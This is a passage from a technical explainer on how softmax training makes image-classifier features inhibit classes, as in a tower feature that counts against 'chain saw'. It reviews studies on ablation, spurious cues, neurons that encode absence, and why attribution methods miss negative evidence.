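The derivative with respect to the logit of any class c is then

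∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c

where y_c is 1 if c is the picture's label and 0 otherwise. In the textbook example with probabilities of 21% for cat, 69% for chicken and 10% for dog, suppose the picture shows a chicken. The derivatives are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. Training moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises "chicken" and lowers the other two, in proportion to the probability that each wrongly received, as Dive into Deep Learning explains. "Cat" gets about twice the push of "dog".

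A feature with value f adds w_c·f to the logit of class c, so the derivative with respect to the weight w_c is (p_c − y_c)·f. Averaged over the training pictures, the gradient is

E[(p_c − y_c) f] = E[p_c f] − E[y_c f]

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from w_c. The first term measures how strongly the feature is associated with the class in the classifier's predictions, and the second measures the same association in the labels. If the first term is larger, the weight falls.

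Suppose the feature never occurs with the class. In one collection of skin photographs, for example, coloured plasters appear beside harmless spots but not cancerous ones. Then y_c is zero in every picture where f is above zero, and the gradient is E[p_c f]. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so the gradient is positive and every step lowers the weight.

This assumes that the feature has one weight per class and is never negative. A direction spread over several activations has several weights per class, and each weight follows the same rule with its own activation in place of f.

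### Towers with few or no chain saws

Suppose 1,000 training pictures contain a tower, with f = 1 in those pictures and f = 0 in all others. None of the 1,000 is labeled "chain saw", but the classifier gives that class a mean probability of 0.02 on them. The gradient for the chain saw class's weight on the tower feature averages 0.02 over these pictures and is zero on all others, so training lowers the weight.

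If 10 of the 1,000 pictures are labeled "chain saw", the push shrinks to 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, and it stops when the mean probability reaches 0.01. If the mean probability drops below 0.01, training raises the weight again. If all the pictures start at the same probability and only this weight changes, the weight has to fall by about 0.7 to bring the probability from 0.02 to 0.01.

With no chain saws among the towers, the weight has no such stopping point. A fall of about 3 brings the probability down to 0.001 and the push down to a twentieth of what it was. The weight keeps falling, more and more slowly, until training ends or a penalty on large weights balances the push.

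The gradient depends on what the classifier already predicts, so a negative correlation in the data doesn't guarantee a negative weight. If stained glass and steeples already bring the chain saw probability close to zero on church pictures, training on those pictures barely changes the tower weight.

The tower feature was also probably active on at least some of Flovik's chain saw pictures. If it were inactive on all of them, removing the feature alone could not change their margins, and any gain would have to come from other features that the weight edit rescaled. The case with 10 chain saws is a better model. Training matches the *average* probability over the 1,000 pictures, so it can lower the probability of "chain saw" on 990 of them even if this also lowers it on the other 10. Those 10 then need a clearly visible blade, or some other strong cue, to offset the tower feature.

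### The largest push goes to classes the model confuses

Training lowers a wrong class's score in proportion to the probability the model gives that class. If "chain saw" gets a mean probability of 0.02 on tower pictures and "golf ball" gets 0.001, the weight from the tower feature to "chain saw" falls 20 times as fast as the weight to "golf ball".

The tower feature counts against chain saws in particular only if its chain saw weight falls further than its weights for other classes without towers. Suppose the chain saw and golf ball weights start out equal and neither class has any pictures with towers. The difference between the two weights then changes at a rate set by E[(p_saw − p_golf) f]. The chain saw weight can end up lower only if, during training, the classifier gave tower pictures a higher probability of being chain saws than of being golf balls.

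At the very start, training probably pushes all the wrong classes down by similar amounts, because an untrained last layer with ten classes gives each a probability of roughly 0.1. Differences appear once other features begin to favour some wrong classes over others.

In a large classifier, each training picture produces a large gradient for only a few classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerated Training for Massive Classification via Dynamic Class Selection*, measured this on a face recognition dataset with about 87,000 people, each treated as a class. After 23 passes through the data, the 1,000 highest-scoring classes for a picture held over 95% of the probability on average, and the gradients were similarly concentrated. Using only the top-scoring 1% of classes at each step, they trained a network that performed as well as one trained on all of them. Their dataset contained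 faces rather than towers, and a ten-class task has no long tail of classes to ignore. But the gradients are computed the same way, which makes a strong penalty on a truly unrelated class surprising.

If the tower feature does inhibit "chain saw" in particular, the two may be connected through a cue that nobody has named, possibly machinery. The pictures that most activated Flovik's tower feature included petrol pumps as well as churches, and Flovik suggests that the classifier uses the feature to recognise certain older, column-shaped pumps. Pumps and chain saws are both machines with metal or plastic casings. A feature for such casings would raise the chain saw score on pump pictures, and training could correct this by making the column shape count against "chain saw".

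Suppose half of the 1,000 tower pictures show pumps and half show churches. If the mean chain saw probability is 0.038 on the pumps and 0.002 on the churches, the average is still 0.02, but the pumps account for 95% of the push. The resulting penalty applies to every tower, including one behind a real chain saw. Lowering the chain saw class's weight on casings can't fix the problem alone, because real chain saw pictures push that weight back up.

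No experiment has tested this hypothesis, and it is open to doubt. Garbage trucks and cassette players are machines too, yet Flovik mentions no improvement for either when the tower feature was suppressed. The classifier's margins on those two classes may have been too large for the edit to matter, or the shared cue may be narrower than machinery. Comparing the chain saw probabilities on pump and church pictures during training would be a first check. Retraining the classifier without petrol pumps, to see whether the tower penalty shrinks, would be a stronger one.

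### One label per picture, from a fixed list

The gradient depends on how often a feature occurs with a label, which can differ from how often it occurs with the object. If a picture shows a chain saw in front of a church and its label is "church", then y_c is 0 for "chain saw", so training uses the scene as evidence against "chain saw" even though it contains one.

A handful of pictures with two objects and one label could create much of a negative link. If the saw is in plain view, the classifier might give "chain saw" a probability of 0.4, and that one picture then lowers the tower weight as much as 20 pictures with a probability of 0.02. It also lowers the blade weight, but hundreds of ordinary chain saw pictures raise that weight again. Few of them contain a tower, so they do little to restore the tower weight.

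Evidence that these pushes affect accuracy comes from object detection, where a program finds and names every object in a picture. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition* that each example of one class is a negative example for all the others. They call the resulting push on a wrong class a "discouraging gradient". A class with ten training pictures gets very many discouraging gradients and few pushes in its favour.

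They tested the idea on LVIS, a dataset with 1,230 classes, by preventing objects of other classes from lowering the scores of less frequent classes during training. Background regions still lowered those scores, since without any negative examples the detector would report rare objects everywhere. In one standard detector, average precision (a detection score out of 100) rose from 7.2 to 11.3 for the rarest classes and barely changed for the frequent ones, from 25.4 to 25.1. So training on examples of other classes had been making the detector worse at detecting rare classes. The experiment doesn't show which features were involved, and rarity can't explain the chain saw result, because Imagenette's classes are of similar size.

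Tan and colleagues used a separate yes-or-no score for each class, but the gradient with respect to each score still has the form p_c − y_c. Replacing softmax therefore doesn't remove the push, and may even prolong it. *Distribution-Balanced Loss for Multi-Label Classification in Long-Tailed Datasets* (2020) notes that softmax updates become small once the correct class is far ahead, whereas separate scores keep moving away from zero independently. A second label would help in the churchyard picture, because y_c would then be 1 for "chain saw" as well.

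Whether a feature counts against a class also depends on the other classes in the classifier. If a classifier only separates chain saws from golf balls, and towers are equally rare in images of both, there is no reason for training to make towers count against either class. Adding "church" and "petrol pump" makes towers useful for telling the classes apart, even though the chain saw images are the same.

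*Spurious Features Everywhere* gives some evidence that the list of classes affects which cues a network uses. Flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus are cues for "flagpole", "hummingbird" and "koala" in the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, but they are classes themselves in the larger ImageNet-21k. For 100 classes, the study compared the class's probability on pictures showing only a cue with its probability on real pictures of the class. A score of 1 means every real picture ranks above every cue-only picture. One vision transformer scored 0.850 when trained on the 1,000 classes alone and 0.917 when first trained on ImageNet-21k.

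The larger dataset also has many more pictures, so the longer list of labels may not be the only cause of the improvement. And the score covers only cues that count in a class's favour. A longer list could create new negative links. For example, when "bird feeder" is a label, a picture of a hummingbird at a feeder has two plausible labels that compete with each other.

### Classes that do worse when their own cue is present

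Moayeri and colleagues found related effects in ImageNet without editing any features, by comparing accuracy on the pictures with the strongest and weakest spurious cues. For most classes, accuracy was higher with the cue, as it is for otters in water. But in the 2023 version of their study, they report that this "spurious gap" was negative for 15.7% of the 357 classes, meaning that accuracy was lower with the cue.

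The most striking reported case is "car wheel." The metal body of a car is a spurious cue for this class because wheels are usually attached to cars. Yet accuracy, averaged over the 89 classifiers, was 54.2 percentage points lower on the wheel pictures where the cue was strongest.

Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to *spurious feature collision*, in which a cue for one class is tied more strongly to another. A car body is some evidence for "car wheel" but better evidence for the car classes. Such overlap was common in their study, where 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of some other class.

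Collision differs from the mechanism Flovik proposes for the tower because the car body *raises* the car wheel logit. Accuracy on car wheel falls because the logit of a competing class rises more. Moayeri and colleagues show that an irrelevant feature can reduce accuracy on a class in many parts of ImageNet, but the way they selected neurons excluded features that directly lower a class's logit.

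Many of these errors are also partly the fault of the labels. When Moayeri and colleagues looked at the classes with the most negative gaps, they found training pictures in which a car, a monitor or a spider was more prominent than the labelled object. They then checked the test pictures against ReaL, a 2020 relabelling of ImageNet that allows several labels per picture:

| Test pictures | Share with objects from several classes |
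|---|---:|
| All classes | 14% |
| Five most negative gaps, cue strongest | 80% |
| Five most negative gaps, cue weakest | 8% |
| All gaps below −20%, cue strongest | 42% |

The second and third rows cover the top and bottom tenth of each class. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so each of these two percentages comes from about 25 pictures, but the contrast is still large. "Sports car" is a reasonable answer for a picture of a whole car, but it counts as an error if the picture's single label is something else.

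Newer annotations suggest that the problem is more widespread than ReaL indicated. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that 33.3% of the images it covers need more than one label, compared with 14.9% in ReaL. The newer figure is higher because the annotators set out to label everything. Not all of these images show two competing objects, since some contain one object that fits several labels, but all of them have a valid label that ordinary single-label training would treat as wrong.

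A spurious gap compares different pictures, which may differ in more than the cue. A photo with a whole car in it, for example, probably shows a smaller wheel. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by altering regions within the same pictures. Blurring the keyboard and desk improved predictions for one class, named "desktop computer" in the text and "monitor" in a figure caption. Blurring removes fine texture but keeps colour and rough shape, so the texture seems to have misled the classifier. As in the tower result, weakening an irrelevant cue helped the correct class. This example is one of a few chosen from 5,000 class-feature pairs for their unusually large effects, so it doesn't show how common this is.

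If the effects come from the data, different networks trained on the same data should share them, and they largely do. Between pairs of classifiers, the correlation of the spurious gaps across classes averaged 0.69, and the gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between classifiers. The classifiers that agreed least with the rest were versions of CLIP trained on captioned pictures from the web rather than on ImageNet.

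### Cues that two classes share

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, from 2022, describes much the same problem, which it calls a *spurious shared feature*. Two classes share a cue, but more training pictures have it in one class than in the other. The classifier then associates the cue with the class where it is more frequent and gets pictures of the other class wrong. Jets of water, for example, appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. The study reports that the classifier labels many fountains with a water jet as fireboats, but doesn't give a count.

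The gradient for a feature's weights depends on how many pictures of each class contain the feature. Suppose 1,000 training pictures contain a water jet, 700 of them fireboats and 300 fountains. Training adjusts the weights on the jet until the mean probabilities on these pictures are 70% for "fireboat" and 30% for "fountain". If nothing else separates the classes, the classifier predicts "fireboat" for all 1,000 pictures, including the 300 fountains. The jet can still have a positive weight for "fountain", since fountains make up a far larger share of these pictures than of the whole dataset.

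A closer parallel to the tower case involves two pictures in the study that show bees on a bird feeder. The classifiers label both "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the available classes. In the training data, this kind of feeder appears only with hummingbirds. Parts of it imitate flowers, which also appear in many bee pictures. The flower-like parts would therefore give "bee" some probability on hummingbird pictures, and training would reduce that probability by making the rest of the feeder count against "bee". This is the same mechanism as in the machinery hypothesis, except that people can see the shared cue. But the study didn't test whether the feeder counts against "bee", and both errors would also occur if it only supported "hummingbird".

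Later work also finds shared cues. Based on a review of several hundred pictures, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) names secondary objects and similarities between classes as major causes of spurious correlations in ImageNet. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only a classifier's output probabilities to search for the patterns it responds to. For the class "baseball player", general signs of outdoor sport outweighed anything specific to baseball, which led to confusion with soccer.

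Tests of newer kinds of models have mostly looked for cues that help. *SpurLens* (2025) examined language models that accept pictures, using the 100 classes from *Spurious Features Everywhere*. For each class, it generated 32 candidate cues and reported the one whose presence improved recognition most. For the fish "tench", reeds improved recognition by 22 percentage points in one model, and a fishing rod improved it by 18 in another. Reporting only the most helpful cue leaves out any that made recognition worse.

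## How common is inhibition in image classifiers?

Years before the tower experiment, researchers had seen that removing part of a network could raise accuracy on some classes. These gains got little attention because the researchers were mostly asking whether single neurons matter.

### Early ablation studies

A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel, which responds to one pattern at every position in the picture. *Ablating* a unit means forcing its output to zero while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated units one at a time in two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18. They had trained both on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. After each ablation, they measured accuracy on each class, using 50 test pictures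 per class for ImageNet and 200 for Places.

Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely affect overall accuracy because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

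Removing a unit slightly raised accuracy on some classes. Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between those classes and the removed unit, and didn't show them in detail. These gains resemble the chain saw result, in which an unrelated class also did slightly better without a feature, but they are weak evidence of inhibition. With 50 test pictures per class, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 2 points. Even if an ablation only shifted margins at random, a few of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would probably gain.

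Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from VGG-16, another convolutional network trained on Places. For each class, they measured how accurately the network told that class apart from all other scenes, a test where guessing would score 50%. They then ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much this accuracy fell when they removed each one. Removing the 20 most important units for "ski resort" lowered its score from 81.4% to 53.5%, while ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

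Removing the *least* important units could raise a class's score. Chance is a less likely explanation because Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effect on different ones. But the score for ski resorts, for example, also rises when the network mistakes fewer other scenes for them, so a gain doesn't necessarily mean it recognises more ski resorts.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured such gains in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and reached 94.6% accuracy. Removing one unit from the first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Removing two other units together raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points when each was removed alone.

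Meyes and colleagues suggest that training makes the network misclassify a few digits so that it gets many others right. This fits how training sets weights, since a penalty that helps on most pictures can hurt on a minority. But the damaged network also made about 2,500 more errors on the 10,000 test pictures. If it now answered "5" more often for all kinds of digits, accuracy on real fives would rise even if the damage had removed no penalty. Counting how often it wrongly answered "5" would help distinguish these explanations.

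Meyes and colleagues also found gains in a larger network. They removed groups of similar channels from VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16 with more layers, trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell for most classes, but for some, the correct label appeared more often among the network's five highest-scoring answers. The gains were larger when they removed fewer channels and when they removed them from layers that mattered less for overall accuracy.

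All three studies measured accuracy, which can rise either because suppressing a feature removes a penalty on the correct class or because it removes support for competing classes. Researchers have to measure inhibition directly to find out how common it is.

### Neurons that respond to something missing

Hesse and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron *encodes the absence* of a concept that inhibits it, because the neuron is more active when the concept is missing. A concept can be any family of patterns with the same effect on the neuron, whether or not people have a word for it. The definition also works for directions in the activations, so it can apply to SAE features.

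As with the tower and the chain saw logit, the simplest circuit combines a negative connection with a source of positive activation. Suppose a neuron helps to recognise Irish setters by computing

max(0, 2 × red fur − 3 × spaniel snout)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With red fur alone, the neuron's activation is 2. Adding a spaniel's snout lowers it to 0. Without the fur, the activation is 0 whether or not there is a snout, so the neuron can't signal that the snout is missing. This is why the circuit needs a positive source. The source can be another concept, as here, an average over the previous layer, or a constant.

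Hesse and colleagues first showed that a very small network can learn this circuit in training. They also point out that inhibition doesn't always require a negative connection. If a layer normalises its activations, a concept can lower one neuron's activation by raising all the others, much as softmax lowers one class's probability when another class's logit rises.

### Pasting inhibiting patterns into pictures

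To look for encoded absences in full-size classifiers, Hesse and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet: VGG19, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classification layers, they did the following:

1. Find the 100 validation pictures that activate it most.
2. Search the validation pictures for the 48 × 48 pixel patches that activate it least.
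3. Paste one of the eight least activating patches into a random corner of each of the 100 pictures.
4. Measure the average activation again.

Pasting anything into a picture covers part of it and creates unnatural edges, and these effects alone could lower the activation. As a control, they pasted in random patches, which have the same effects. They also tried the patches that activate the channel most.

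| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation by 0.30, and the least activating patches lowered it by 2.04. The extra drop must come from the patches' content. Larger patches had a stronger effect. With 64 × 64 pixel patches, the average fell to −0.38, compared with 2.41 for random patches of the same size.

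The transformer's figures aren't directly comparable. Its summary token hardly responded to the patches, so Hesse and colleagues used the lowest activation among all of an image's tokens. The least activating patches lowered this value only slightly more than random patches did.

They then counted how many channels or neurons the least activating patches inhibited by a statistically significant amount compared with random patches:

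- **VGG19:** 512 of 512
- **ResNet-50:** 2,036 of 2,048 (99.4%)
- **ViT-B/16:** 615 of 768 (80.1%)

These counts show that nearly every channel has some pattern that inhibits it, but not that inhibition plays a large part in ordinary pictures. Hesse and colleagues used the most extreme of millions of patches. A channel adds up its inputs with both positive and negative weights, so a search that large will almost always find something that lowers the total. Even an untrained network with random weights might pass this test, and testing one would show how much of the effect comes from training.

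The effect also varied between layers. Hesse and colleagues repeated the test on the third block of layers in each of ResNet-50's four main stages:

| Stage | No patch | Random | Least activating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Relative to random patches, the drop was large in the first and last stages and modest in the middle two. Hesse and colleagues suggest that missing textures and other simple patterns are already informative early on, that the middle layers mainly build features from what is present, and that the absence of whole features becomes useful near the final decision. ResNet-50's skip connections carry earlier activations past a block of layers and add them to the block's output. The measurements may understate inhibition because they were taken before this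 addition.

### From activations to predictions

A lower activation affects accuracy only if it changes the prediction. Hesse and colleagues tested this on every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For each image, they found the channel in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the prediction, then pasted the eight patches that activated that channel least along the image's border. The prediction changed in 84% of the images, compared with 8% when they pasted eight random patches in the same places.

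Much of that difference probably has little to do with inhibition. A patch that lowers an Irish setter channel might show a spaniel's face, which is also positive evidence for "Sussex spaniel". The classifier's prediction could change because the spaniel's logit rises, even if the setter's logit stays the same.

To remove this effect, Hesse and colleagues ran a second version in which no neuron could become more active than it had been in the original picture. This is a fairer measure of inhibition because the patches could only suppress activations, not activate detectors for other objects. Predictions changed in 8.2% of the pictures with the least activating patches and in 3.5% with random ones, a difference of 4.7 percentage points.

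Hesse and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate, since they chose the patches for only one channel per picture. But few ordinary pictures contain eight patches selected to suppress the most important channel. The result shows that inhibition can change a classifier's answer, but not how often it causes mistakes in practice.

The restriction also excludes the kind of inhibition that may explain the chain saw result. A tower in a picture should raise the activations that represent towers, and negative weights in the last layer could then lower the chain saw logit. A test that blocks every rise in activation would miss this effect. The 8.2% therefore includes concepts that suppress neurons, but not concepts that activate a neuron which then lowers a class's logit in the next layer.

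### Most of the known examples involve similar classes

Hesse and colleagues also examined which concepts cause inhibition. In ResNet-50, they selected channels that supplied at least 5% of the positive evidence for a class. For each channel, they compared the class's most activating patches with the least activating patches from the whole validation set.

They found that features of closely related classes often inhibited the channels supporting a class. For example, one channel that supported "Border collie" had a low activation for patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This inhibition can help when the collie's snout is partly hidden, because the absence of Leonberger features is still evidence for "Border collie".

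The evidence for this pattern is qualitative. Hesse and colleagues illustrate it with three channels, and for each, they hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to make the concept clearer. As a check, they had ResNet-50 classify the patches, and in each group it labeled at least one patch as a related class: an eft (a young newt), a German shepherd and a squirrel monkey. Dogs make up more than a tenth of ImageNet's classes, so it is less surprising that one dog breed inhibits a channel for another.

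Still, the pattern fits how training penalises the classes that a classifier confuses most, and two dog breeds are much easier to confuse than a church and a chain saw. A tower that inhibits "chain saw" is therefore less expected than a spaniel's snout that inhibits "Irish setter", and needs stronger evidence to establish.

But unrelated inhibitors may well exist. Hesse and colleagues show all eight patches for two of the channels, and the patches contain several different concepts. They didn't count how many inhibiting patches came from related classes, so we don't know how common the unrelated ones are. Imagenette's ten classes also include no closely related pairs, such as two dog breeds, so any inhibition that fine-tuning created between its classes had to involve less similar ones.

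### Suppressing one feature may change nothing

In 2026, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* found much weaker effects. The study used ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. An SAE with 8,192 entries described the activations at each of 49 positions in a picture. Eight features were chosen because they looked meaningful, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and each was tested on the 50 patches where it was most active.

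Setting a feature to zero at its most active position lowered the margin by 0.007 on average. Setting it to zero at all 49 positions lowered the margin by 0.113, compared with 0.001 for a randomly chosen feature. No prediction changed in any of these tests.

The parts of the picture where the features were active did matter. Blurring the area around the selected patch lowered the margin by 4.9 on average and changed 22% of the predictions, while blurring a random area of the same size changed 4.5%. The author concludes that the classifier's evidence is probably spread over many features, so removing one leaves most of it in place.

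This result suggests that a recognisable feature need not have a large effect, but it provides little evidence about how common inhibition is. Most of the features were active mainly on one kind of aircraft. For three of the eight, all 50 patches came from a single class. Removing a Boeing 747 feature from pictures of 747s mainly tests how much the feature helps the classifier recognise a 747. Testing whether it counts against another class would require pictures of that class in which the feature is also active.

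One feature came closer to such a test. It responded mostly to the fairings that cover the flap mechanism under a wing, and only 36% of its patches came from its most common class, the Airbus A330. Suppressing it at all 49 positions left the average margin unchanged to three decimal places. The feature may have had almost no effect, or gains in some pictures may have cancelled losses in others.

Flovik removed nearly all accuracy on churches by suppressing one feature, and the contrast with the aircraft study may come partly from how each edited the features. The aircraft study changed only one of 8,192 SAE entries, whereas Flovik's rule also affects other features. Setting only the tower feature to zero would help test the chain saw result. If the improvement disappeared, it probably depended on the other features Flovik's rule affects.

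## Why do the usual explanation methods miss these effects?

Flovik writes that the link between towers and chain saws would be difficult to find without targeted edits to the network, and most common explanation methods would have missed it. But the tower feature sits just before the last layer, so the classifier's weights already show how it affects each class.

### Heat maps cover only what is in the picture

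An attribution map gives each pixel a number for how much it raised or lowered a class's score. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, starts from a blank picture, gradually fades in the real one, and adds up how the score responds to each pixel along the way. People usually compute the map for the class the picture shows, which makes it a *target attribution*.

A target attribution for "chain saw" can mark a tower as negative only if the picture contains a tower. Otherwise, the tower feature is inactive and contributes nothing to the logit, however negative its weight. Hesse and colleagues argue that this hides most evidence based on absence, because pictures of a class rarely contain the things that count against it. The classifier would penalize towers because few chain saw pictures contain them, and for the same reason, attributions for those pictures would rarely show the penalty.

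### Many methods discard the minus sign

A picture of a chain saw in front of a tower would solve that problem, but many heat maps still wouldn't show the penalty. Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class's logit, adds up the channels at each position, and sets negative totals to zero. If the total over the tower is −0.8, the map shows zero there, as it would for an irrelevant patch of sky. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back to the pixels. Other methods keep only the size of each attribution, so they would highlight both the tower and the blade.

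Keeping the sign only partly solves the problem. Adding the same number to every class's weight for a feature leaves the predictions unchanged, but Oh and Noh show in *Beyond Softmax* that it makes the heat map brighter or darker wherever the feature is active. Two classifiers that make identical predictions can therefore have very different maps.

Oh and Noh avoid this problem by training a copy of the last layer to give each class a separate yes-or-no score, which makes the sign of a weight meaningful. The original layer still makes the predictions, and the copy supplies the heat maps. But they then set the copy's negative weights to zero, because they want maps of the evidence *for* a class. Even if they kept those weights, the weights might not show inhibition in the original layer, since a newly trained copy may not penalise the same features.

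### Most methods look for what excites a neuron

Feature visualization searches for the input that activates a neuron most, either by adjusting pixels or by picking real pictures. If towers inhibit the neuron, the resulting picture will not contain one. Most pictures have no tower, so viewers have no reason to notice that one is missing.

The pictures that most activate the tower feature itself show churches and petrol pumps, which tells us nothing about its effect on chain saws.

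Explanations of how a network builds its features often describe only the simpler features it combines, such as detectors for ears, legs and eyes that together form a rabbit detector. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) object in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* that such explanations leave out what negative weights do, even though about half of a typical network's learned weights are negative.

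Some methods describe neurons using the word "not", but they don't necessarily find inhibition. Mu and Andreas's 2020 method looks for the logical formula that best matches where a neuron is active, such as "dog and not grass". A neuron can fit that formula simply because grass doesn't excite it. Hesse and colleagues pasted patches showing the "not" concepts into pictures that strongly activated the neurons. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones, so the concepts had almost no inhibitory effect.

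### Accuracy can hide the effect

Classifying four more chain saw images correctly would raise overall accuracy on Imagenette by only 0.1 percentage points. Suppressing the tower feature also made the classifier miss more petrol pumps, which could easily have cancelled that gain.

Accuracy on chain saws alone is more sensitive, but it depends on which pictures are in the test set. If 2% of chain saw pictures contain a tower, that is about 8 of the roughly 390 in the test set, and a penalty that causes errors on half of them lowers chain saw accuracy by one percentage point. If the share is 0.1%, the test set probably contains no such picture, in which case ordinary testing can't reveal the penalty. New test pictures from the same source will usually also have too few chain saws with towers.

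### Two small networks with known inhibition

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem on two networks small enough to check every weight. The first imitates a motion detector in the fruit fly, in which rightward motion excites a neuron and leftward motion inhibits it. An approaching predator grows in the fly's view, so its edges move in both directions, and the inhibition stops the neuron from responding as it would to rightward motion alone.

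They set this network's weights by hand. It takes two consecutive video frames, and its first layer has one channel for each direction of motion. The first output subtracts the leftward channel from the rightward one, and the second output averages the two. If each channel is 1 when its motion is present, the outputs are:

| Video | First output | Second output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rightward motion | 1 | 0.5 |
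| Motion in both directions | 0 | 1 |

Without the subtraction, both outputs would be 1 for the second video, and the network couldn't classify it. But when Hesse and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the first output on the rightward video, the method highlighted only the rightward motion. The patch that activated this output most also showed only rightward motion. Someone relying on these results would think the output simply detects rightward motion and wrongly expect it to respond strongly to the second video.

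The second network learned its weights from 20,000 small pictures. Each had 8 to 12 coloured pixels that weren't green, and half also had one green pixel. The network was trained to detect whether a picture had the green pixel. After training, red and blue pixels raised the "no green" output, and a green pixel lowered it.

Target attribution for the "no green" class highlighted the red and blue pixels, which carry no information about the label because both classes have the same number of them on average. The green pixel determines the right answer, but it never appeared in the attribution maps because pictures of this class don't contain one.

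Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual explanation, which looks for a patch to swap between pictures of two classes so that the network's answer changes. It correctly picked out the green pixel. But swapping out that pixel removes both support for "green" and a penalty on "no green". Either could change the answer, so the explanation couldn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both. Flovik's accuracy results don't settle this question for the tower either.

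With only two classes, penalizing one differs from supporting the other only if each output is a separate yes-or-no score. This network's loss, binary cross-entropy, is usually applied to scores of that kind. Under softmax, the two effects are equivalent unless there is a third class.

### Looking at other classes, and at the lowest activations

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to the standard methods. The first, *non-target attribution*, computes a class's attribution map on pictures of other classes, which are more likely to contain features that inhibit that class. On the video with motion in both directions, the map for the first output marked the leftward motion as negative. On pictures with a green pixel, the map for "no green" marked that pixel as negative.

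The maps also showed that red and blue pixels counted against "green", even though they were equally common in both classes. The weights leading to the two outputs were roughly negatives of each other, so whatever raised one output lowered the other. A feature can therefore inhibit a class without being negatively correlated with it in the training data.

Researchers could compute "chain saw" maps on pictures of churches and petrol pumps and look for negative values on the towers. They would also need maps for an unrelated class such as "golf ball", because towers might lower the logits for both classes equally.

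A negative value on the tower would still not prove inhibition, because attribution maps are noisy. Hesse and colleagues inserted a known inhibitor into pictures and compared the average negative attribution before and after. In the green pixel network, the average rose from 0 to 10.4. In a classifier of skin photographs, where the inhibitor was a coloured plaster, it rose from 927 to 1,469. The plaster had a clear effect, but the average was already high without it.

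Non-target attribution also takes a lot of compute, because each picture needs a map for every class. Imagenette's test set requires about 39,000 maps, which is manageable, but ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures require 50 million.

The second change is *feature visualization by minimization*, which searches for the input that lowers a neuron's activation most. The search has to use the value before ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. In the motion network, the patch with the lowest value for the first output showed leftward motion. For the second output, the lowest value was exactly 0, which correctly indicated that nothing in the videos inhibited it.

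Minimization can make non-target attribution practical by narrowing down which pictures to run it on. Hesse and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the second-to-last layer, they found the ten patches that activated it least and computed attributions only on the pictures containing those patches. Negative attribution averaged 178.25 on these pictures, compared with 112.44 on ten random pictures.

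The shortcut finds pictures with more inhibition than usual, but part of the difference may come from how Integrated Gradients works. Its values add up to the output for the real picture minus the output for the blank one, so pictures with low activations tend to have more negative attribution whatever they show. A search for the most extreme patches could also miss a weak inhibitor, and the tower may well be one.

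### Pictures that excite and inhibit at once

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, doubt that the images that inhibit a neuron most explain much. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so a value far below zero has the same effect as one just below it, and producing very negative values can't be the purpose of the neuron's negative weights.

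They also tested whether people can work out what inhibits a feature from what excites it. They showed 48 participants six image crops that strongly excited a feature in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and asked them to pick the most exciting and the most inhibiting of nine new crops. Participants were good at finding the exciting crop in all three layers tested, but they found the inhibiting crop more often in the first layer than in the two later ones. In the first layer, a feature excited by orange above black is inhibited by black above orange, whereas the pairings in the later layers looked arbitrary.

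The argument about ReLU doesn't apply to class scores, because nothing sets negative logits to zero and softmax uses the differences between all logits. But the experiment suggests that the pictures with the lowest "chain saw" scores might look like a random mixture to a person.

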